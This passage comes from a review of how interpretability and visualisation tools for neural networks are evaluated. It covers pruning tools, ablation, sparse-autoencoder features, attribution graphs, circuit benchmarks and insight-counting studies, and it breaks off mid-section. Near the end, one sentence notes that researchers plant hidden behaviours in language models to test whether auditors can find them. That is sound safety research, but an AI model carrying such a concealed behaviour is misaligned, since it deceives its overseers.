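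People also wrote short labels for the groups. The average similarity in meaning between labels for the same group was 0.51 for the tool's groups and 0.59 for the hand-picked ones, compared with 0.30 between labels for different groups.

This is good evidence that people can recognise the tool's groups, and it is much better controlled than an expert's remark that some units look alike. The random sets also show how readily people see a pattern where there is none. But Park and colleagues did not remove any units, so the study does not show whether the network needs all the units in a group. They suggest tracking accuracy while pruning as future work.

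Bocini (2025) similarly complains that researchers who claim to understand a single unit commonly rely on how selectively it responds. The thesis proposes a score that gives equal weight to selectivity, causal impact, robustness and agreement with human judgement. The four component scores would be more useful than the total for finding redundancy, because a unit can have a clear meaning that everyone agrees on and still be unnecessary to the network.

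### A person against an algorithm

Engineers already have software that prunes networks automatically. The simplest methods delete the weights closest to zero, and others delete the units they estimate to be least important. To be useful for pruning, a visualisation tool has to help its user choose what to delete better than this software does, or equally well with less computing.

*ViNNPruner* (Schlegel, Schiegg and Keim, 2022) lets users add their own deletions to those of two automatic methods. Schlegel and colleagues report that they could remove whole channels from an image network without reducing its accuracy, but they give no figures and ran no user study.

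CNNPruner comes closer to a real test. Silencing every unit in turn is slow, so the tool estimates importance as

|activation × rate at which the loss changes with the activation|

and users decide how many of the lowest-ranked units to delete in each round. In one example, the researchers reduced a network that tells cats from dogs from 2,200 units to 182, while accuracy fell only from 92.76 to 92.64 per cent. The automatic rival did worse, but it deleted half of the remaining units in every round, so it could only stop at a few widely spaced sizes. Li and colleagues concede that it would do better with smaller steps, at a higher computing cost. A fairer rival would have taken the smallest steps possible for the same computing time.

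Their other comparison is fairer. While pruning a network that sorts photographs into six kinds of scene, the researchers noticed that accuracy on buildings had fallen sharply. They looked at pictures of the units and decided that the software had deleted two that were useful for buildings, so they restored these and deleted two others. They ran each plan ten times to reduce the role of luck.

| Average of ten runs | Software's choice | Revised choice |
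|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all scenes | 85.18% | 85.30% |
| Accuracy on buildings | 81.46% | 86.17% |

The revision clearly helped with buildings but made almost no difference overall. Based on the researchers' counts of changed answers, the network classified about 21 more photographs of buildings correctly per run, and about 17 fewer of other scenes. That could be a good trade if buildings matter more, and deciding which mistakes matter is a sensible job for a person. But software that ranked units only by their effect on buildings might have made the same choice. The researchers also picked the units by studying test photographs and then measured accuracy on the same test set, which favours their plan.

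### A test that would settle the claim

A convincing test would compare three sets of units of the same size from the same layer: those that users flagged as redundant, those chosen at random, and those that a pruning algorithm ranks lowest. Researchers would silence each set and measure the loss on images the users had not seen. They would then retrain each pruned network for the same time and measure the loss again.

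Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user flags 20 of a layer's 64 units as redundant, and silencing them raises the loss by 0.02. The researchers also silence 100 random sets of 20 units, which raises the loss by 0.30 on average and never by less than 0.10. The user has almost certainly done better than chance. But if silencing 20 units chosen by an algorithm also raises the loss by only 0.02, the algorithm could have done the job without the user. And if all the pruned networks, including the random ones, recover fully after retraining, the layer was too large, and it hardly mattered which units were removed to shrink it.

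The test needs many random sets, because a single set could be unrepresentative. It should also include several users and several networks. At least one network should have few redundant units, because any tool will look good on a network that can lose half its units without harm.

None of the papers on these tools reports such a test. CNNPruner's scene example includes a human choice, made by the tool's developers, and an automatic one, but no random one. Silencing random sets in networks as small as the ones in these papers would add that comparison with little computing time and no extra participants.

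### When other units take over

Even a well-run ablation can mislead, because other parts of a network may compensate for the missing one. Suppose that unit a copies a positive signal x, and that a backup unit c computes f(x − a), where f turns negative numbers into zero. The next layer adds a and c. Normally a equals x and c is zero, so the sum is x. If a researcher silences a, then c becomes x and the sum does not change. Silencing only c does not change the sum either, but silencing both units reduces it to zero.

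When two units carry the same signal, an ablation test that silences one unit at a time gives both an importance of zero, and an engineer who deletes every unit with a score of zero will destroy the signal. It is safer to delete one unit and then recalculate the scores for the rest. CNNPruner recalculates between rounds, but it can delete many units in one round, possibly including both units in such a pair.

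The example also shows that a unit can be removable even if it carries the whole signal in the intact network, as unit a does. This makes no difference to an engineer who wants a smaller network, but it matters to a safety researcher who wants to know which units produced an output. In large language models, too, later layers can partly make up for a missing component without retraining.

A network can compensate for removed units much more when it is retrained. If it recovers after two thirds of a layer is removed, the removed units may have been idle, or the remaining ones may have learned to replace them. Measuring the loss both before and after retraining helps to tell these apart. If the loss barely rises before retraining, the network could already perform well without the units. If the loss rises a lot and then returns to its original level after retraining, the network was using the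 units but could learn to do without them.

### Duplicates that come from the autoencoder

In tools that display features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), apparent duplicates may come from the SAE rather than the language model. A larger SAE often splits a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, a small SAE might have one feature for cats, while a larger one has separate features for cats in stories and cats in veterinary advice. The pages for these two narrower features on a site such as Neuronpedia could look very similar.

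These two features look alike but are not redundant in either of the other senses. Suppose cats appear in 10 per cent of texts, and each feature has an activation of 1 on a different half of those texts and 0 everywhere else. The correlation between the features is then about −0.05, and removing either one would leave half of the texts about cats with no active cat feature.

An SAE may also represent one pattern in the language model with two features that point in nearly the same direction and are active on the same texts. Deleting one of them would shorten the SAE's list of features, but it would not remove any of the language model's own units or weights.

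Researchers can check for both problems by training a second SAE on the same layer, with a different size or different random starting weights. If the pair of features does not reappear, the first SAE probably created it. Ablation is less helpful for overlapping features. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95 (identical directions have 1), removing the first from the model's activations leaves only about 31 per cent of the second's length. Ablating either one would then raise the loss by a similar amount, whether or not the model distinguishes between them.

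## Can a tool show how simple features build into complex ones?

Removing a unit shows whether a network needs it, but reveals little about what the network builds from it. Showing this is the aim of CNNVis's requirement R4, and tools attempt it by drawing lines from units in one layer to units in later layers. Whether the lines can show it depends first on what they measure, which differs between tools.

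### Four meanings of a line

The thickness of a line can represent the *weight* of a connection, which is the same for every input, or its *contribution*, which is the earlier unit's activation times the weight and so changes with the input. It can also represent *co-activation*, how often the two units are active together, or a *measured effect*, the change in the later unit when a researcher silences the earlier one.

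These can rank the same links differently. A link with a weight of 2 from an inactive unit contributes 0, while a link with a weight of 0.5 from a unit with an activation of 4 contributes 2. In the invented example below, a car unit with no bias receives input from four earlier units while the network processes a side-on photograph of a car.

| Earlier unit | Weight | Activation | Contribution | Active when the car unit is active | Fall in the car unit when silenced |
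|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlights | 2 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Wheels | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 2 |
| Curves | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 90% | 2.5 |
| Road surface | 0 | 3 | 0 | 95% | 0 |

Each measure ranks a different unit first. The headlight unit has the largest weight, but no headlights are visible. The road unit has no connection to the car unit, and they are active together only because cars are usually on roads. The curve unit has the largest measured effect because it also drives the wheel unit, whose activation is 0.8 × 5 = 4. Silencing the curve unit removes its own contribution of 0.5 and the wheel unit's contribution of 2.

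A tool can legitimately draw any of the four, provided that the user knows which one is on the screen. Weights are the natural choice for describing a network in general, but in large language models they can be very misleading. Ameisen and colleagues found that features that are never active together can still have large weights between them, which they call *interference*. A significant proportion of even the very largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

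Their partial remedy is to adjust each weight by how the two features behave on real text:

adjusted weight = weight × average(source activation × target activation) / average(target activation)

If the two features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero, however large the original. This adjustment makes the strongest links of a typical feature much easier to interpret. It also hides some real links, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as it.

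### Links between units in image networks

Summit, presented by Hohman, Park and colleagues in 2019, draws a diagram for each class of image. For each photograph in the class, the software estimates how much each unit contributes to the units in the next layer. It then counts how often each link ranks among the strongest, so a thick line marks a link that does so in many photographs. The diagram for the tench, a fish, includes units that respond to people's hands, because many training photographs show anglers holding their catch. This discovery is plausible and useful, but it came from reading the diagram. A researcher could test the link by silencing the hand units and checking whether the network still recognised a tench.

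NeuroCartography also lets users follow a concept from layer to layer, but its user study tested only the groups of units, not the links between layers.

Olah and colleagues put their account of one small part of GoogLeNet to a much more demanding test. The network has units that respond to curves in particular orientations. The researchers read the weights to work out how these units use earlier detectors for lines and simpler curves. They then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following this account, and it behaved much like the trained units. An ablation can show that a curve detector depends on certain line detectors, but not how it combines them. A handmade detector will probably fail if the account of how they combine is wrong. However, the method is laborious, and curves have a simple geometry that makes the right weights easier to guess than those for a dog's head.

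Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, automate the search for links and test them on many units. Their software starts with a later unit and the 50 image patches that activate it most. It looks for the few units in the preceding layer, usually 16, whose removal would do most to change which patches those are. Trying every combination would take too long, so the software scores each earlier unit as

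importance = activation × average slope

where the slope is the rate at which the later unit's activation changes with the earlier unit's, averaged as the earlier activation rises from zero to its actual value. The averaging matters. Suppose the later activation rises one for one with the earlier activation up to 3 and then stays there. If the earlier activation is 4, the slope at that point is 0, which would suggest that the link is unimportant. The average slope is 0.75, and 4 × 0.75 = 3, which is exactly what the later unit would lose if the earlier one fell silent.

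Cao and colleagues compared removing the chosen units with removing random sets of the same size from the same layer, using 100 random sets for each later unit. In every layer they tested, removing the chosen units changed the top patches more on average, and few random sets had a larger effect. When they removed single units, the importance score correlated above 0.6 with the measured change in every layer. The correlation weakened as they removed larger groups, which is a reason to be careful with diagrams that add up many small links.

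They also compared their score with ranking by weight size, as used in the earlier work on circuits. After removing the 16 units that each method chose, they counted how many of the original 50 patches were still among the top 50. Removing NeurFlow's choices displaced about four more patches than removing those chosen by weight size in ResNet50, and less than one more in GoogLeNet. So at least in GoogLeNet, weight size was nearly as good a guide between neighbouring layers as their more complicated score.

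In the most practical example, NeurFlow was used on photographs that ResNet50 had wrongly classified as bees. It found one group of units that seemed to respond to pink petals and another that seemed to respond to green backgrounds. When the researchers silenced either group, the network no longer classified the photographs as bees, while silencing random units made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the network relied on the flowers and leaves.

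It is weaker evidence about how features combine. A unit that responds only to petals and a green background together would lose its activation if either group were switched off, but so might a unit that adds the two and responds only to a high total. Cao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to describe how the features in one layer combine to form those in the next. They gave the great white shark as an example and judged the descriptions by eye.

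### How software builds an attribution graph

In language models, the nearest equivalent of these diagrams is the attribution graph. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software that produces these graphs for models with up to 14 billion weights. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes the information at each token.

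The software first replaces the MLPs with *transcoders*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts the MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. Whatever the transcoder gets wrong goes into the graph as an *error node*, which has lines going out but none coming in. The software then fixes the attention pattern, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, at its values for this prompt, along with the factors that rescale activations. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum:

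input to a feature = sum of (source activation × weight) over all earlier nodes

Each term is one line in the attribution graph, so each line represents a contribution. Finally, the software works backwards from the most likely next tokens and removes the nodes and lines that have little influence on them.

Fixing the attention pattern makes the sums exact, but the graph then leaves out why the model attended to one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it does not show why the model drew on that word, which is the interesting part. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list but does not show how the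 model picked out 1945.

Newer graphs fill some of this gap. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could produce graphs with attention features for a small Qwen model, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. For each attention feature, the user can see which pairs of other features caused it to draw on a particular token.

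A standard graph also leaves out inactive features. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that other features switch off when a question is about a well-known person. An explanation of why the model answered must include that suppression, but the graph doesn't show it.

### What the scores measure

Two scores indicate how much of a graph consists of readable features instead of errors. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that can be traced from the output back to the input tokens without ending at an error node. The *completeness score* is the share of incoming lines that start at something other than an error node, with lines into influential nodes counting for more. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) defines versions of both scores for graphs whose features a user has sorted into groups.

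A tiny graph shows the difference. Suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from feature F and 20 per cent from an error node, and F gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For completeness, the output has an influence of 1 and F has an influence of 0.8, so the score is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.67

The completeness score gives partial credit for the readable steps in a path even when other steps are unreadable. The replacement score counts only influence that is readable from end to end, so long paths score poorly on it. If each of four steps is 80 per cent readable, only 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of the influence counts.

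For one prompt taken from a patent, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a *cross-layer* transcoder, whose features can feed all later layers directly. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which tends to produce longer paths, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Pruning also lowers the scores. In a graph for an invented acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes that the default settings keep, and 0.58 with 27.

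Neither score measures faithfulness. A graph with no error nodes would score 1 on both, even if the transcoders reached the right output by a different route from the model's. The scores also usually apply to the software's graph, not to the simplified diagram that most people see. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their hand-drawn diagrams because these leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that only indicate that the text is a mathematics problem.

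Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say they chose their published examples from these successes. The estimate is useful because few makers of visualisation tools report one, but it rests on the researchers' own sense of satisfaction. The share of graphs from which they drew a correct conclusion could be lower, and a less expert user might succeed with fewer still.

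Some failures are easy to spot. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so a user can see that the graph explains little. A graph that has few error nodes but shows the wrong mechanism is more dangerous, because users are less likely to notice the failure.

### Testing a line by changing a feature

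Researchers test whether the original model works as a graph suggests by altering features inside it. In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

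Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. Before the swap, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44 per cent. Afterwards, "Austin" fell to 9 per cent, and "Sacramento", the capital of California, became the most likely answer at 30 per cent. This is persuasive evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, because an unrelated disturbance might have made "Austin" less likely but is very unlikely to have made "Sacramento" the top answer.

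However, the changes were very large: Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. Ameisen and colleagues say that setting a feature to zero is often not enough to change the output, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. They typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. A researcher who can adjust both the strength and the layers has many chances to get the expected result. Lindsey and colleagues guard against a related problem by choosing their labels and groups before they measure the effects.

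Random controls would help here too. In the one Birardi and Paulo describe, the researcher also alters a random set of features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer as the set under test. If altering the random set changes the answer as much, the labels don't help explain the answer.

A more basic difficulty is that some lines are almost certain to pass. Suppose a line from A to B represents a weight of 0.5 times an activation of 4. If the researcher silences A and keeps attention fixed, the input to B must fall by 2, because the software calculated the line from the same weights. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this. The informative test is whether the change in B then affects C and the output as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.

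In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues silenced every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on the features downstream. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. That is a good result, although some of the agreement may come from direct lines, for which a mismatch was very unlikely.

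The results are worse across more layers. The researchers made the same changes to the original model and to the version from which they draw the graph, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably with each further layer. Short paths in the graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones, although long paths would best show simple features building into complex ones.

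Even a successful test may confirm only the general structure of a graph. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model were adding 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should make the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The separate path for the last digit seems real, but the graph did not let the researchers predict the exact answer.

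### Benchmarks for circuits

These experiments test particular lines, but they do not show which method finds the best set of lines. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on the same tasks and models. One of its two tracks concerns *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a task. Each method ranks the network's components or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked ones and replaces the signals through the rest with signals from an altered prompt. A good method preserves the model's behaviour with few connections. The benchmark repeats this for circuits of many sizes, so a method cannot score well just because one cut-off happens to suit it.

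The methods that did best on this track either estimate each connection's effect from slopes, as NeurFlow does, or learn which connections to switch off. The other track tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. There, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary units. This is a reason for caution about tools that draw graphs of such features, although finding a variable and tracing its causes are different tasks.

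A circuit that keeps a model's behaviour intact may still be the wrong one, because two different circuits might both do so. Researchers can check whether a circuit is right only in networks whose circuit they already know. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a short program into the weights of a network similar to a language model, so every connection has a known purpose, but such networks look unlike trained ones. For InterpBench, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks to carry out a known program in designated parts, while the other parts have no effect on the answer. Researchers can then calculate how often a method ranks a real connection above a false one, which would happen half the time by guessing.

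The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes a network of this kind, but its circuits consist mostly of large components, such as whole MLPs, and a method can do well even if no one can say what a component represents. The networks with known circuits are also far smaller than the models that people want to understand. Lin and colleagues describe SynthSAEBench, which has 16,000 artificial features that are known in advance. It tests whether an autoencoder finds the features, but not whether a graph connects them correctly. Barez and colleagues list evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

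A project called Weightpedia sets a demanding standard for explaining single connections. Its two researchers study a small model, trained on computer code, in which most weights are zero. They remove one weight at a time, look at the texts where its removal matters most, and try to write a short program that predicts when the weight will matter. Lin and colleagues describe this as a goal and have only initial examples so far. If it succeeds, it will test an explanation of a connection on new inputs, which few of the graph studies do.

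### Do people read the graphs correctly?

There is very little evidence on this. The studies of attribution graphs described here test the model or report what expert authors concluded. None gives people a graph and scores their answers against a known mechanism.

Reading a graph takes effort, since even a pruned one often has tens of thousands of lines. Citing Lindsey and colleagues, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that a researcher needs one to two hours to label and group the features of one graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that process images as well as text, also relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

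Experts make mistakes when they label features. In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found numerous errors in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the mistaken one fits 32 + 43. Most subjects can't be checked this completely, and the researchers suspect that their labels for other features, such as those concerning refusals, are worse.

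Several teams are now automating the labelling. Patel and colleagues had a language model group the features of 15 graphs that people had already annotated. A second language model read a description of each group and tried to identify which one of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time for the groups people had made and 81 per cent for automatic groups of a similar size, compared with 22 per cent for random groups. On a related test with snippets of text, the human-made and automatic groups both scored 82 per cent.

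The automatic method also found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Those questions were a favourable case because everyone knew what the missing step should be. Patel and colleagues also ran the method on 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had a language model pick the ten most promising graphs. They found two of those interesting.

The group scores are weak evidence of whether anyone understands the links, because the grouping method uses only the feature descriptions, the prompt and the model's likely next tokens, not the lines. A group called "Texas" can be coherent even if the lines into and out of it are wrong.

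Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, come closer to testing what a reader could infer. They label each group by which input tokens drive it and which output tokens it promotes. A language model that sees only the label then predicts those effects. On eight groups from the capitals task, predictions from human labels had an average correlation of 0.78 with the actual input effects and 0.65 with the output effects. For automatic labels, the figures were 0.77 and 0.81. The human label "state" scored only 0.48 on outputs, compared with 0.81 for the automatic description. A short label that looks clear on a diagram can therefore leave out much of what the group does. However, the test used a language model as the reader and covered only eight groups from one well-studied task.

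A test with people could use the interventions that researchers already run. Participants would predict what the model will write after a particular group of features is suppressed or swapped. Some would see the real graph for the prompt, some the same labelled groups with the lines shuffled, and some only the prompt. The Dallas example would be too easy, since anyone who knows American geography can guess "Sacramento" without a graph. Better prompts would have two plausible mechanisms that lead to different answers after the intervention, so that participants would need the lines to predict which answer to expect.

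## Does a tool help people discover things in data?

Exploring data is the hardest of the three claimed uses to score. Susan, the imaginary ActiVis user who noticed the "What is" questions, opened the map without a set question, so nobody could have written down the right answers beforehand. To get around this, researchers count the things people notice, plant patterns in the data and see who finds them, or check people's findings on new data.

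### Counting insights

Saraiya, North and Duca (2005), in *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*, developed the counting method for tools that biologists use to study gene activity. They define an insight as a single observation about the data. Participants think aloud while they explore, and the researchers later watch the videos and record each insight, how long it took and whether the participant had been looking for it. A biologist rates each insight's value from 1 to 5. An observation that one gene is highly active in one experiment scores 1 or 2, and an insight that confirms, contradicts or creates a hypothesis scores 4 or 5.

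Thirty people each used one of five unfamiliar tools on one of three datasets until they felt they would learn nothing more. Users of Spotfire, a commercial tool, had the most insights. The total value of their insights was also significantly higher than for users of GeneSpring, which had more features but was so complicated that two of its six users gave up after about 45 minutes. HCE, a free tool, produced the fewest insights overall but did best on a dataset about three flu viruses, where it led to five insights that users had not been looking for. A test with set questions would probably have missed those five. Only two people used each tool with each dataset, so HCE's result on the flu data could be due to two unusually observant people.

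The method's main weakness is that a false insight can count as a success. Saraiya and colleagues had two experts check for errors, and they found some by two HCE users, who may have read the colour scale backwards. But this check only catches misreadings of the display, not patterns that are really there but arose by chance. One participant noticed a regular cycle in the activity of some genes, measured at five points in time, and suggested explanations involving the immune system. Five random numbers alternate between rising and falling about 27 per cent of the time, so noise alone would produce hundreds of apparent cycles among the dataset's 1,060 genes. The cycle may have been real, but new hypotheses received credit under the scoring scheme before anyone had tested them.

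### How many insights are false?

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured the problem with artificial data, so that they knew which patterns were real. More than 60 per cent of the insights people reported were false. Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and insights*, contrast this with a study that gave people specific tasks, in which about 20 per cent were false. Open-ended exploration may lead to a higher proportion of false insights, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

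People can be wrong this often without being careless. Suppose a user glances at 200 possible patterns, of which 20 are real. The user notices 16 of the real ones (80 per cent) and mistakes 27 of the other 180 (15 per cent) for real ones. Then 27 of the 43 reported insights, or 63 per cent, are false, even though the user judged most of the patterns correctly.

One way to reduce false discoveries is to test each insight on new data. Another is to demand stronger evidence the more patterns the user has looked at, which requires keeping track of even the patterns they dismissed. Zgraggen and colleagues found that this kind of correction can work about as well as new data. In an online experiment, Sarma and colleagues found that some ways of displaying uncertainty also led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction, though people still did worse than a standard statistical correction.

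Tools for sparse autoencoders face the same problem, because they offer so many features to look through. In the SAEfarer sessions, Kerrigan and colleagues used an autoencoder with 6,144 features for the news classifier. Users can rank these features by how often the classifier is wrong on the texts that activate them. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10 per cent of texts, and 1,000 of the features are active on only five texts each. By chance, about nine of those features would have at least three errors out of five and appear near the top of the ranking. Users can filter the list, but the surest check is whether the error rate stays high on other texts.

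### What a map of activations preserves

Maps such as the one in ActiVis raise a further problem, because a pattern on the map may not exist in the activations at all. t-SNE, the most familiar method, starts with the distance d between each pair of activation lists. For each point i, it turns the distance to every other point into a similarity,

exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²)

and scales the similarities to add up to 1. The software chooses the width σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then scatters dots on a plane, calculates their similarities there from 1/(1 + d²), and moves the dots to reduce the mismatch

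Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is a pair's original similarity and q its similarity on the map. The mismatch is large if two points that were close together end up far apart, and much smaller if two distant points end up close. The map therefore mostly keeps neighbours together. UMAP, a popular alternative, links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked dots together and pushes other dots apart. It also adjusts for how tightly packed the points are.

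This adjustment makes the sizes of clusters on the map misleading. If neighbours are 1 unit apart in one cluster and 10 units apart in another, t-SNE uses a width about ten times as large in the second. Neighbours in both clusters then have a similarity of about exp(−0.5), or 0.61, before scaling, so the map may draw the clusters equally large.

Distances between clusters are unreliable too. A point 10 widths away has a similarity of exp(−50) and one 20 widths away has exp(−200). Both are practically zero, so the difference between them has almost no effect on how far away the software draws each point.

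The usual measures of distortion are *trustworthiness*, which falls when dots have false neighbours on the map, and *continuity*, which falls when the map separates true neighbours. For n points, and counting the k nearest dots as neighbours (with k less than half of n),

trustworthiness = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ(r − k)

The sum covers every dot that is among a point's k nearest on the map but was not originally, and r is that dot's original rank by distance. Continuity uses the same formula for the opposite error, summing over the original k nearest neighbours that are no longer among the k nearest on the map, and r is their rank on the map.

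For example, suppose four points A, B, C and D originally lie on a line at 0, 2, 5 and 9, and the map wrongly moves D to −1. With k = 1, the fraction in front of the sum is 1/8. A and D are now each other's nearest neighbours, but each was originally the other's third nearest, so each adds a penalty of 2, and trustworthiness is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. For continuity, A's original nearest neighbour, B, is now its second nearest, which adds a penalty of 1. D's original nearest neighbour, C, is now its third nearest, which adds a penalty of 2. Continuity is therefore 1 − 3/8, or about 0.63.

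A user who thinks a cluster contains similar inputs is relying on trustworthiness, and one who thinks two clusters are really separate is relying on continuity. Neither measure tests whether the sizes of clusters or the gaps between them are right. A map that preserves every point's nearest neighbours scores 1 on both, however far apart its clusters are.

### A discovery from a map

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, used t-SNE maps to explore networks that recognise digits and objects. One of their discoveries led to a change that they could test. On a map of house-number photographs, each digit formed two clusters instead of one. They opened the images and found that one cluster held dark digits on light backgrounds and the other held light digits on dark backgrounds.

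They reasoned that the networks would do better without this irrelevant difference, so they converted the photographs into edge images, which look the same either way, and retrained both networks. The simpler network's accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points, from 77.38 per cent, and the better one's by 0.65 points, from 93.76 per cent. The double clusters disappeared from the new maps.

The two kinds of digit are almost certainly a real discovery, because anyone can see the difference in the photographs and t-SNE was given no information about it. The explanation for the higher accuracy is less certain. Converting photographs to edges also removes colour and some fine detail, and Rauber and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of preprocessing was already known to be potentially helpful on this dataset. Inverting the light-on-dark images and changing nothing else would have been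 a more specific test. The gain was also only 0.65 points, so repeated training runs would have been useful.

They could have made some of their other findings without a map. For instance, they found a wrongly labelled photograph by inspecting the better network's only two errors among 2,000 training images, and a plain list of errors would also have shown them those two.

They also mapped an untrained network, which is a useful control. To measure how well a map separates the classes, they calculated the share of each dot's six nearest neighbours that belong to the same class as the dot, then averaged this over all the dots. For handwritten digits, the average was 89 per cent for a map of the raw pixels, 84 per cent for the network before training and 98 per cent after it, so most of the separation came from the images. For house numbers, the average in the simpler network rose from 21 per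 cent before training to 67 per cent afterwards, which is good evidence of learning.

This score does not measure distortion, since a map that wrongly gathered each class into its own tight ball would score 100 per cent. Rauber and colleagues warn that another run of t-SNE, from different starting positions, may not reproduce the outliers in their maps. They advise users to measure a map's quality first and to ignore any part where the quality is low.

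### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

Rauber and colleagues knew their data and were free to follow whatever looked interesting. To test whether other people would notice a hidden problem, researchers can plant one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted *spurious correlations*, patterns that go with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. For example, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of children in one age group, and a network learned to use the tag. They also planted stripes and blurred backgrounds.

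A network counted as faulty only if adding the planted signal to other images made it assign them to the associated class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound only if that figure was below 10 per cent.

In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw highlighted pixels, scores for how much the classifier depended on named concepts, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. The researchers warned one group, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were:

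| What people saw | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People clearly rejected the faulty network only when they had both a warning and concept scores. This is a much less impressive kind of discovery, because somebody has to think of the right concept before the software can score it. Adebayo and colleagues also tried software that cuts images into pieces to use as candidate concepts, but it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples they tested.

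The medians suggest that highlighted pixels and concept scores made people a little more suspicious of the faulty network, but a rating doesn't show whether they had found the fault. The researchers asked people to explain their ratings, and the share who named the planted signal would be a more direct measure. The pixel methods also raised false alarms in separate tests without users, often highlighting the tag even in networks that did not depend on it.

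Adebayo and colleagues tested only three kinds of explanation, all on images, and other methods may do better. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations after all. Researchers now also plant hidden behaviours in language models to test whether auditors can find them.

### Do groups of errors lead to correct hypotheses?

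Susan found the "What is" questions by reading through misclassified examples. *Slice discovery* software is meant to make this easier by sorting a network's errors into groups, or slices, that seem to have something in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such groups.

In one study, 15 people were shown 40 slices, which are sets of photographs in which a network had trouble detecting an object. Two leading algorithms produced the slices. In a baseline condition, people saw random samples of the network's errors instead. For each set, participants described a kind of photograph on which they thought the network did badly. A hypothesis might be that the network misses stop signs in snow. Participants produced 180 hypotheses across all the sets.

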